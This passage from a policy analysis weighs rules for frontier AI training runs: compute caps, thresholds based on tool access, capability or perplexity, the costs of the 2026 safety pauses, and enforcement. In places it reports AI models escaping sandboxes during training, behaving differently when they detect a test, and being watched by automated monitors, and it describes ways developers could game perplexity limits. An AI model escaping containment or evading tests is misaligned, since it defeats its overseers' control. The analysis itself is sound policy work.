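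Purchases wouldn't stop, though, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, these and other uses take 60 percent of AI compute even without a cap. A company might also build a large cluster in advance if it knew when the cap would end. A cap with a published end date is therefore more likely to create an overhang than one with no end date or one that also limits the supply of chips.

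A government could also hold the cap still for two years and then raise it in small steps. The overhang argument is an objection to lifting a cap suddenly, which a planned pause can avoid. But rules sometimes end suddenly, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. A cap that depended on an international agreement could end just as fast if a major country withdrew. A daily rise would limit the damage because the legal limit would never fall as far behind the available chips as it would during a pause.

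How much a rising cap helps depends on how fast it rises. If capacity grows fivefold a year, a cap that rises by 0.1 percent a day is 12-fold behind after two years. To prevent any overhang, the cap would have to rise as fast as capacity, by 0.44 percent a day, and it would then no longer slow anyone down. If capacity grows only 2.25-fold a year, the 0.1 percent schedule leaves a 2.4-fold gap after two years, which is much easier to manage. A regulator would need good data on chip stocks to choose between these rates.

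### Does gradual growth give people time to learn?

Even when the limit rises smoothly, models grow in steps. If a developer starts a large run every six months and the cap rises fivefold a year, each run can be 2.2 times the size of the last. That is still far better than a 25-fold jump, since the developer can study and use each model before training the next. Dalrymple doesn't say which day's limit applies to a run. At the same growth rate, using the last day of a 100-day run instead of the first would raise the limit by 55 percent.

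After a sudden jump, a developer could still stop partway through the larger run to test checkpoints, for instance at four and 16 times the old amount of compute. These tests would find some new abilities, but they wouldn't replace months of experience with a model in ordinary use. OpenAI discovered the faults of its long-running model only after giving it to a few staff.

Time helps only if people use it, and OpenAI did not use the five weeks after its staff noticed the escapes of May 2026. A schedule that raises the cap every day regardless of events would have kept raising it during those weeks. Dalrymple's inspectors could have paused the runs concerned, but the limit for everyone else would still have risen. It would be safer to suspend the daily rise after a serious incident until investigators had found the cause.

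### Could a vote keep pace with secret discoveries?

The expert board can't lower a threshold in response to a discovery it doesn't know about, and most important discoveries now happen inside companies that don't publish their methods. A developer may use a new method in a training run of two to six months, then use the model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. If outsiders notice the gain nine months after the discovery, efficiency will have risen 2.3-fold at the threefold yearly rate, or 5.6-fold at the tenfold rate. Even an immediate vote would then come after the run it should have prevented.

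A developer that reported a discovery would lower its own limit, so it would have a strong reason not to report it. Erben and colleagues also warn that a company might disclose an advance, without using it itself, to trigger a change in the threshold at a moment that hurts its competitors. And since laboratories differ in their methods, a cut that suits the company with the best methods would be too severe for a company without them.

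The board would also struggle to decide how far to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues say that measuring efficiency at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive, and they ask whether regulators could pay for targeted experiments. Small experiments could mislead the board if efficiency gains grow with scale. Tests at 10^15 FLOP would have put the transformer's advantage at about sixfold, but it was 26-fold in a run 30 times larger.

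Confidential access would help, because evaluators working inside companies could tell the board how much compute each new model needed to match an older one without revealing the developer's methods. But evaluators who can't examine model design, like METR's at Anthropic, might see that a model had improved without knowing whether a new method, better data or more compute was the cause.

The board could also start from the opposite default. The threshold would fall by 0.3 percent a day, and the board would vote to slow or stop the fall if developers showed that efficiency was growing more slowly. Developers would then have a reason to open their records, because the threshold would otherwise keep falling at that rate. They would probably still hide evidence of faster progress, and if efficiency were actually growing tenfold a year, the threshold would in effect loosen by a factor of 3.3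 a year. The falling threshold would also leave more chips idle or in other uses, which would make the jump larger if the rule collapsed.

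## Is training compute the right thing to measure?

If a regulator has to keep adjusting a threshold because methods improve, counting operations may not be worthwhile. Compute matters for safety only because it helps predict how capable a model will be, and capability helps predict how dangerous it will be. A regulator can test a finished model directly, but a rule about accidents in training needs a trigger that the developer knows, or can estimate well, before the run begins.

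### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute meets that condition, and Heim and Koessler give several other reasons for using it. It is easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. It rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares developers with small budgets. It is also fairly hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a weaker model.

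Training compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's loss falls as its training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objective. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute would all track risk more closely than training compute does. But these are harder to measure, and some other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release, which is too late to be useful.

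They therefore give compute a limited role. Regulators should use it to decide which developers to look at and to make those developers invest in understanding their models. Regulators may also attach precautions to a compute threshold, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Precautions during training fit this condition well, because a developer could start with strict isolation and relax it as test results come in. A ban doesn't, since a run that never starts produces no results that could justify lifting the ban.

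Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that without a filter, regulators would have to order expensive tests for every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous, and that start-ups would suffer most. The piece assumes that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was fair in 2024, because frontier language models had always been the ones with the largest training runs, but it looks weaker since OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

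### The case that compute predicts risk poorly

In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the Canadian AI developer Cohere takes the opposing view, arguing that compute has no well-established link to risk. Compute is only one of the things that determine a model's ability, which is itself only one of the things that determine risk. Doctors can use a weight threshold to identify newborns who need extra care because low birth weight does have a well-established link to harm. Cohere's paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led its research lab.

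To support the first half of this argument, Cohere points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The gap in training compute is much smaller than the gap in size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so C = 6ND gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Falcon therefore had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The better model still used less compute, so the example does count against compute as a measure of ability, but much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

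Some of the evidence from Gupta and colleagues has the same problem. They describe a model with 170 million parameters that scores 81.7 at picking out objects in images, while a model with 3 billion scores 73.4. They also report that researchers improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while cutting the required computation from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. An Nvidia A100 could do 17.6 billion operations in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so these figures must be the computation needed to process one image, not to train the model.

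A small model trained on the right data can match a large one at a narrow task, and some narrow tasks, such as selecting military targets, are dangerous. This is a serious problem for compute thresholds meant to prevent misuse. It matters less for those meant to prevent accidents during training, because a model that can only outline objects in photographs, however well, has no way to act on other computers.

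Cohere adds that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. For a training run, the setting means the sandbox, the tools and the monitoring, and compute doesn't measure any of these. Both Cohere and Gupta and colleagues also complained that no existing model reached the American threshold of 10^26, but Grok-3 did in 2025.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Cohere would accept thresholds that change over time and work alongside other measures, and Heim and Koessler agree that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a model needs. Neither side's evidence supports a cap based on compute alone. The two sides disagree mostly about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss.

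### Where compute and danger come apart

The most familiar problem is that better data and methods can improve a model without any extra training compute. Removing duplicate or low-quality text from the training data can do this, for example. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's models improved steeply in 2026 by the company's own measurements, and OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. A compute threshold would measure only the compute part of that investment.

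Training on a larger model's outputs has a similar effect, since the student gains some of the teacher's ability using little compute of its own. A rule can count the teacher's compute too, as Dalrymple proposed. But the student often poses less risk of accidents than that total suggests. Somebody has already built and used the teacher, so its test results and track record are a good guide to what the student might do, and surprises are less likely. This doesn't apply when a developer trains on another company's model without access to its test results or anything like its containment.

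Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, gets 100,000 tokens to work through a problem instead of 10,000. Each attempt then takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOP. Even a million such attempts take only 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the training compute. A model could therefore become dangerous only when allowed to work for longer, with no change in its training compute. Transformer suggests counting the compute spent on use as well. That might help with released models, but a developer can change the length of attempts at any time, so no figure fixed before training would remain accurate.

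The gap is widest in RL with tools. Suppose the developer gives the same model 100,000 programming tasks, each taking 50,000 tokens, and trains on every attempt. Generating and learning from each token takes about eight operations per parameter, so the whole stage uses 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 0.05% of the pretraining compute, yet this is the only part of training in which the model can run commands. A rule that counts all the compute used to train a model will include this stage, but the total barely changes when the model gets tools.

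Scaling laws don't close this gap either. Heim and Koessler point out that the laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute, and they used this as a reason to leave later stages out of the count. But this also limits their case, because the best evidence that compute predicts ability comes from pretraining, where accidents are least likely. A regulator can't use that evidence to predict what another 10^22 operations of RL will do.

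### RL compute or tool access as the trigger?

One remedy is a separate threshold for RL compute, which would direct attention to the right stage of training and be simple to add to existing rules. But RL compute includes runs on mathematics problems in which the model uses no tools, and researchers count RL compute in several incompatible ways.

A compute threshold also measures the wrong thing. If a model occasionally finds a way out of its sandbox, the risk depends on how many attempts it makes, and the same compute allows a small model more attempts than a large one. With 10^23 FLOP and attempts of 10,000 tokens, the 400-billion-parameter model can make and learn from about 3 million attempts, while a model a tenth of its size can make 31 million. The smaller model is probably worse at escaping, so it may not be more dangerous overall, but an inspector would learn more from the number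 of attempts with tools than from the number of operations.

Outsiders would have trouble checking either figure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all the compute they use, recording the type of work, model, data and chip time for each job. The log is meant to verify that companies are shifting compute away from making models more capable, but an auditor could also use it to find RL runs. Dean and Larsen say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. That might be good enough to verify a slowdown, but an error of that size could hide a training stage many times larger than the tool-using stage in the example above.

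Tool access is a simpler trigger. A developer knows before the run whether the model will have tools, because someone has to build the environment and connect it. The definition should cover any run in which a program carries out what the model writes, including searches of stored documents, because a developer may wrongly believe its sandbox is offline, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

That definition would include a great many harmless projects. Students now use a single machine to train small models to write and run code, and nobody would gain from a safety case for each project. A better rule would probably combine the two measures. It could require every run with tools to meet basic conditions, such as no unnecessary network connections, a record of attempted escapes and a working stop button. If the model's total compute passed a threshold, the run would need a full safety case as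 well. ROME would have fallen under the basic conditions, which might have been enough given the harm it did, and OpenAI's research models would very probably have needed the safety case.

A developer could still try to avoid the rule by calling its run an evaluation. The rule should therefore apply whenever someone connects a large model to tools, whatever the purpose. This would cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

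Tool access is a good guide to when precautions should start, but without data on accident rates, it is little help in deciding how strict they should be for a model of a given size.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are attractive because the strictness of precautions should depend on what the model can do. Amodei prefers them to caps on compute, according to Diario TI. During a run, the developer can test checkpoints and stop if one crosses the threshold.

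A regulator has no model to test at the start of a training run, so it would have to apply the threshold to the developer's previous model. For example, if a developer's current model can break into a third of the systems in a standard test, the developer might need stronger isolation before it starts training a more capable one. This rule is reasonable for a developer that improves its models in small steps, but it would work badly for one about to make a large jump and would not work at all for one without a previous model.

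The developer could try to forecast the new model's score, but differences in test scores are a poor measure of differences in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but the step from 20 to 30 percent on a test may represent a much smaller gain in ability than the step from 80 to 90. This is a bigger problem for safety margins than for thresholds, because a regulator applying a threshold only needs to know whether a model is above or below it. If the danger is thought to begin at 60 percent and the last model scored 40, nobody can say whether it would take one more training run or three to gain the remaining 20 points.

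Capability tests also depend on the developer's effort and on how the model behaves when it detects a test. A company that would rather not cross a threshold can easily stay under it by testing less thoroughly. Somebody also has to choose the tests. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has said it prefers this approach without naming a concrete measure.

### Perplexity

Pachocki of OpenAI proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers compare their models by perplexity. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman wrote in a statement for OpenAI that perplexity, together with other evaluations, was the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds.

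For example, suppose a model predicts a four-token text one token at a time and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e to that power, or about 3.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. If a better model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 for the same text, its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.2.

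Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a trigger. It improves when data or pretraining methods improve, so a fixed perplexity limit would not loosen each time somebody found a more efficient way to pretrain. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

Perplexity is also very easy to measure during pretraining, because an unfinished model can already predict text. Running the 400-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which the cluster in the earlier 100-day example could do in less than a second. A developer could check perplexity every day with almost no extra compute.

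### Forecasting perplexity before a run

Before the run, the developer would have to forecast perplexity from smaller models with a scaling law. A simple form is

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

Here L is the log-perplexity after pretraining with C operations. E is the floor, set by the part of the text that no model could predict, and k and a are constants that the developer works out from the smaller models.

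Suppose three trial models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP have log-perplexities of 1.14, 0.98 and 0.86. These values fit a curve that approaches a floor of 0.50, with the distance to the floor shrinking by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. The curve predicts 0.77 at 10^25 FLOP and 0.70 at 10^26. If regulators set a minimum log-perplexity of 0.70, the developer could train with up to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

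Suppose the third measurement had been 0.87 instead of 0.86. The best fit then has a floor of 0.63, and the forecast reaches the limit of 0.70 only at 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. An error of 0.01 in one measurement raises the permitted compute about 15-fold. A real developer would use more than three trial models and get a steadier forecast, but the example shows why it matters that nobody knows the floor. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the faults that Pachocki acknowledges. He adds that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will mean larger leaps in ability, so the forecast would be least reliable near the floor, where it matters most.

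A forecast also has to come from the developer, since only the developer has the trial models. An outsider can estimate compute from a list of chips, but would have to take the perplexity forecast largely on trust. But the developer can replace the forecast with a measurement as pretraining proceeds, so an independent evaluator with access to checkpoints would soon detect a false forecast.

### Scores from different developers

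Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. Outsiders therefore can't check the figures, as Diario TI also notes. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

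Other companies' scores would not be comparable even if they were published, because the companies use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 1.00 per token, while one that splits it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.25 and looks much worse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI has also objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

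This fault seems largely fixable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same score. An independent body could also write or collect a new test text and keep it secret. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) corrected for differences in tokens and tested 19 freely downloadable reasoning models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text that appeared after the models were trained. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so the choice of text may matter less than critics fear, at least when nobody is trying to manipulate the score.

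### Gains that perplexity doesn't register

Perplexity also covers only pretraining, which is harder to fix. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity at all. Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters by fitting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to its base model's perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best freely available models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued even if perplexity had not improved. The 95 percent range is wide, from 35 to 75 percent.

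If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts that it applies so directly. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would spend more on everything else, including RL, so the share of progress from those other sources might well be higher under a cap.

That would be perverse for a rule meant to prevent training accidents, since it would shift effort from the safest stage to the one where models have tools. Perplexity would work better as a condition for moving from pretraining to RL. By the end of pretraining, developers can measure the score instead of forecasting it, and the model has not yet received any tools. A developer whose base model had passed an agreed level could then be required to show that its isolation and monitoring were good enough before starting RL. OpenAI's plan to tie the first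 threshold to monitoring is roughly similar, but the company has not given a value for that threshold.

Companies now want the lowest perplexity they can get, but a limit would also give them a reason to cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to make the model less confident. If it normally gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a small change to its last step could turn these into 0.67 and 0.33. Its first choice stays the same, but when that choice is right, the loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.41. An auditor who knew about this trick could easily undo it, but probably not every trick of this kind.

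### Choosing among the measures

Compute is still the best way to find the relevant developers early, mainly because an outsider can check it. Connecting the model to tools is the best signal for when the strict precautions should begin, and tests of the previous model and of checkpoints are the best guide to how strict they should be. Perplexity could be a better measure than compute for the pretrained model if an independent party measured it on a common text. The ratings below are judgements about accidents in training, and the measures would rank differently for a rule about misuse after release.

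| Measure | Known before the run? | Can outsiders check it? | Related to accident risk? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, closely for pretraining | Mostly, from chips and duration | Weakly; tracks ability but ignores tools and isolation | Fairly, if the count includes earlier models |
| RL compute | Roughly | Only with detailed logs | Moderately; includes RL without tools | No; counting methods differ and risky runs can be small |
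| Tool access | Yes | Only with access to the developer's systems | Strongly for whether a model can get out, weakly for how much harm follows | Fairly, with a broad definition |
| Capability of the previous model | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | Fairly strongly, if the next model is a small step | Partly; developers can test less thoroughly |
| Capability of the new model | No, only from checkpoints | Yes, with access to checkpoints | Strongly for how much harm a model could do | Partly, for the same reason |
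| Perplexity | Forecast only; measured by the end of pretraining | Not on private code; yes on a common secret text | Moderately; covers the base model but not RL or tools | No, once a worse score brings lighter rules |

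## What would the rules cost, and could they be enforced?

Safeguards on a training run take time, chips and staff away from making the model more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own training in 2026, and their disclosures are the best available evidence of how much of these resources safeguards use.

### The price of the 2026 pauses

OpenAI has not given a cost for the two-week pause in RL training that it announced in August 2026, or for the longer hold on its largest run. Help Net Security reports that the company's new security standards took a lot of engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. Altman said the pause would affect later releases but not the next model, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. Much of the cost would therefore have appeared only months later.

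OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20 percent to its inference compute, the compute it uses to generate text. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that the 20 percent is measured against the monitored compute, not the company's total chips or budget.

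The increase is much smaller for a whole training run. In the earlier RL example, the 400-billion-parameter model writes 64 answers and the developer trains on eight of them. Writing takes 5.1 × 10^17 of the 7.0 × 10^17 FLOP, so monitoring adds about 15 percent to the RL stage's compute. If the developer trains on every answer, monitoring adds only 5 percent, because updating the model takes three times as much compute as writing. If RL makes up a fifth of the run's compute, the run's total rises by 1 to 3 percent. Chip time probably rises somewhat more, since chips tend to work less efficiently when they generate text.

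False alarms also waste time. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If false alarms stopped a run for an hour every day, the run would lose about 4 percent of its time.

Anthropic's delay was longer: it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, though it continued smaller research projects. Amodei expects those projects to make up some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others.

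Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity under one set of contracts from December 2026, according to its stock market prospectus, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. Leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion. The six-week delay costs less than that, because Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments.

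Lost sales could also cost billions. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter covered by the prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue then grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If all that growth came from new models and arrived six weeks late, revenue would be about 16 percent lower, or roughly $2.6 billion a quarter, until the company caught up. This assumption is pessimistic because customers also find new uses for existing models.

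Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its share indexes.

### Why voluntary pauses are a poor guide

A company that pauses voluntarily can choose a convenient time, continue its other research and resume when it likes. An official might stop a run when stopping is most expensive, and the developer would have to wait for a decision before resuming. In this respect, a legal rule could cost more than the pauses of 2026.

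But a company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to competitors. A law that slows every developer would prevent much of that loss, so each company's costs could be lower than in 2026. The public may lose more, however, because no competitor would release a similar model in the meantime.

It is also hard to know what the voluntary pauses changed. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The blog accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Yicai reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI. Some commenters suggested that companies could use safety to explain a run that was going badly.

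Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability would also make the rules cheaper, because a developer who knows months ahead that a review will take two weeks can schedule other work for its chips.

### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

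A safeguard pays for itself if

Δp × H > C

A safeguard is worth its cost if Δp × H > C, where Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, H is the harm the accident would do, and C is the cost of the safeguard. For illustration, suppose a delay costs $200 million and the accident would do $100 billion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to below 0.8 percent.

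The table gives the reduction needed for other invented costs and harms:

| Cost of the safeguard | $1 billion accident | $100 billion accident | $10 trillion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| $200 million | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 billion | Never pays | 3% | 0.03% |

For a leading developer, $200 million may be too low an estimate of the cost of a six-week delay. That sum would pay for only about two days of Anthropic's SpaceX capacity, and the delay could easily cost billions. If it cost $3 billion and prevented a $1 billion accident, it would not be worthwhile even if the accident were otherwise certain.

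Nobody knows the accident rate in large training runs, how much a particular safeguard lowers it, or how bad the worst accident could be. Only the safeguard's cost can be measured reasonably well, and the developer has those figures.

The formula is still useful for comparing safeguards. If a run costs $1 billion and monitoring adds 3 percent, the monitoring costs $30 million. To justify that cost, it would have to lower the probability of a $100 billion accident by only 0.03 percentage points, while a $3 billion delay would have to lower it by 3 percentage points. That is a good reason to require monitoring and isolation before imposing long delays, unless there is evidence that monitoring and isolation won't work.

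The formula also applies to all the runs a rule covers, taken together. If 20 runs a year each cost an extra $200 million, the total is $4 billion a year. The rule pays for itself if it prevents one $100 billion accident every 25 years.

A developer making this calculation for itself will choose too little safety, because other people bear much of the harm. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, the $200 million delay is worthwhile to the company only if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by more than 2 percentage points. Amodei would keep existing liability law, so a company could still owe damages for carelessness even if it had followed the AI rules. That would make developers bear more of the harm they cause, but a start-up could not pay for an accident that large.

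Almost any cost would pass a cost-benefit test if the harm to be prevented is on the scale of human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that many people put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10 percent, and they consider even that unacceptable. But their figure concerns future AI in general, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how much one extra precaution in one training run would lower the risk.

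### Large and small developers

The cost of an audit or a safety case depends only partly on the size of the run. If compliance costs $5 million, it adds 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one. Lawmakers have set revenue thresholds to try to spare small companies the extra work, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that start-ups dispute whether the thresholds do so.

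The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Anthropic of promoting rules that only established companies could afford. It also complains that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually gain control of the regulation meant for them.

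Setting the threshold near the frontier partly addresses this criticism, because a company that can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP can probably pay for an audit. Dalrymple's recursive count would create a larger problem, because a small company that fine-tuned a large open model could face the same inspections as the company that built it. A lighter process for short runs without tools would avoid much of that burden.

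A limit on the largest runs might even hurt the incumbents. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, so a six-week delay at the frontier would erase about a third of that lead. A long ban could instead protect the incumbents, because it stops newcomers from building anything better. The three Berkeley professors who defend a global pause in Mint acknowledge that it could turn today's frontier developers into "privileged monopolists" unless regulators limited their market power.

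### Cautious and careless developers

Cautious companies lose the most when safeguards are voluntary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. It notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

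Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't limit the pace of development unilaterally, beyond accepting embedded evaluators. Its six-week delay is a modest exception. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but a company can't do that indefinitely if it needs the revenue to pay for its chips.

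A law that applies to everyone removes this disadvantage only if the authorities catch violators. If they rely on developers to report their own accidents, a company that hides an accident gains time over competitors that report theirs and have to pause.

### One country and its rivals

National rules create a similar problem between countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think a pause in the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. Safety checks would reduce the lead much more slowly than a pause. If they added two weeks to each of two frontier runs a year, the United States would lose about a month of its lead each year. If they added six weeks to each run, it would lose almost three months a year, and the whole lead could disappear in two to four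 years. These estimates assume that Chinese companies have no similar checks and that nothing else changes.

Some safeguards could also protect a country's lead. A rival gains more time by stealing a finished model's weights than it would from a two-week delay for a safety review, so strict security may benefit a country even if its competitors don't adopt it.

The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of an AI race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing China what went wrong in American training runs might do more for a joint rule than tightening export controls. But sharing those details could also help a rival improve its own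 models.

### People waiting for the benefits

Slower training can delay new medicines and other benefits. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* asks how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Nobody can answer that confidently, but patients who die during the pause can't benefit from a cure that arrives later.

The usual reply is that existing models remain available, and 80,000 Hours argues that people have barely begun to use what those models can do. This is persuasive for a delay of a few weeks, since hospitals and laboratories need much longer than that to adopt a new tool. It is less persuasive for a pause of many years, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities.

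### The risk of giving regulators too much power

An agency that can block a training run can misuse that power, for instance by favouring companies close to the government. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, therefore recommends that any new rule avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to abuse. It also recommends limiting rules to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues concede that their much stricter plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

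Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* compares attempts to control AI with the war on drugs and predicts that they would drive development underground. The comparison fits small models better than frontier models, which need data centres that are hard to hide. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an independent appeal would reduce the risk of abuse. Doing nothing is also risky. Fist and colleagues warn that a public backlash could lead to much cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

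### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output.

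Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn others automatically, including price-fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit production. A good safety reason probably wouldn't save an agreement that courts condemn automatically. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

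The legal risk therefore depends on the form of the agreement. Holland & Knight considers a joint promise to slow capability development much riskier than an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule. An existing law on joint research offers only part of the protection the companies would need. Amodei has asked for government mediation or an exemption.

OpenAI's perplexity proposal could run into problems with competition law. OpenAI probably didn't make an unlawful agreement by publishing its own figures, because it acted alone. But according to Mowshowitz, Altman also hopes that developers can agree on common limits. If they all promised not to train a model below a certain perplexity, they would be agreeing to limit how good their products could become.

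The American Conservative calls the likely result a cartel. Supporters can reply that the companies would still compete to sell their existing models. But slower releases would weaken that competition over time, because old models would face fewer new ones. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since each company would be following a government order rather than a deal with its competitors. Embedded evaluators don't require such a deal either.

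### Relying on developers to report

Self-reporting is the cheapest form of enforcement because the developer already knows how much compute it plans to use, which tools it will connect to the model and when something has gone wrong. Employees can expose a false report if the law protects them from retaliation.

A fine deters a company concerned only with money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the amount saved by cheating. If skipping a safeguard saves $200 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a safety framework would not deter such a company, even if the state caught every violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual revenue. For Anthropic, with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, that is about $1.05 billion, which would be enough if the chance of getting caught exceeded 19 percent. Regulators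 would need either a good chance of finding violations or penalties beyond a fine, such as an order to stop the run.

### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Governments could also require cloud providers to identify customers who rent enough computing capacity to train a large model. SB 1047 contained such a rule, and the US Commerce Department proposed another in 2024. These checks would help regulators find developers they didn't know about.

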